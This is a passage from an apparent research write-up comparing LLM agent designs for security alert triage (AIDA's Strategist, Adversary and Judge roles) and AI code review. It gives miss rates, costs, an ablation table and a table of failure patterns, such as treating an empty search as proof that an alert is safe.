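AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%), compared with 91 for Direct-Prompt. It escalated 18.4% of alerts, compared with 10.8% for Direct-Prompt, but that is barely more than the 18.0% needed to catch every attack. Of the 95 additional alerts it sent to analysts, 84 were attacks. AIDA costs about 11 cents per alert, while the cheapest of the five approaches costs less than 2 cents.

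The separate challenge is not the reason AIDA misses so few attacks. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts and was right every time, a far better record than self-review. But all 31 were false alarms, so the Strategist had already caught every attack that AIDA caught. A test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, shows the same thing:

| Version | Attacks caught | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
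|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full design, using less than a fifth of the tokens. Letting the Adversary make the final decision was significantly worse than using all three roles. The full design's lead over the other two versions could be due to chance.

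AIDA's low miss rate is therefore probably due more to the Strategist's instructions. They say that a missed attack is worse than a false alarm and that an empty search doesn't mean an alert is harmless, and they tell the Strategist to try different searches when the first ones find little. They also say that when an alert concerns scanning, the alert itself may contain the only evidence. The advice about scanning suits ALERT-BENCH particularly well, since nearly all its attacks are scans and the name of the detection rule is almost enough to identify them.

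Tsegai and colleagues refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same network, but AIDA also did well on a second network, where it caught 19 of 20 attacks with two false alarms. It missed the other attack after searching the logs for a web address and finding only the original alert. All three roles accepted that result as enough.

GitHub's more expensive settings do something similar in code review, using a second AI reviewer that can drop mistaken warnings. GitHub's published figures compare whole settings, so they don't show what this reviewer contributes or how many correct warnings it removes.

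AIDA's results suggest that a challenger would help code review most by removing false alarms. To help catch missed bugs, it would also have to challenge reviews that end without comments, for example by asking whether anyone checked how the payment service handles repeated requests.

None of the five patterns has clear evidence in both tasks. "Untested" in this table means none of the studies above made the necessary comparison.

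| Pattern | Alert triage | Code review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating an empty search as proof of safety | Strong association with missed attacks | Seeing only the change led to more misses and false alarms, which is a different problem | Untested in review |
| Gathering less evidence before closing a case | Four of five approaches | Effort behind reviews without comments is unknown | Untested in review |
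| Self-review that does more harm than good | Both approaches that used it | Detection and judged usefulness rose for all four models | Different |
| Verdicts that change with the framing | No separate results | All eight models, when judging single functions | Untested in triage |
| Overlooking mistakes by the same model | No direct counterpart | Lower recall on Codex's code, for unclear reasons | Untested in triage, unresolved in review |
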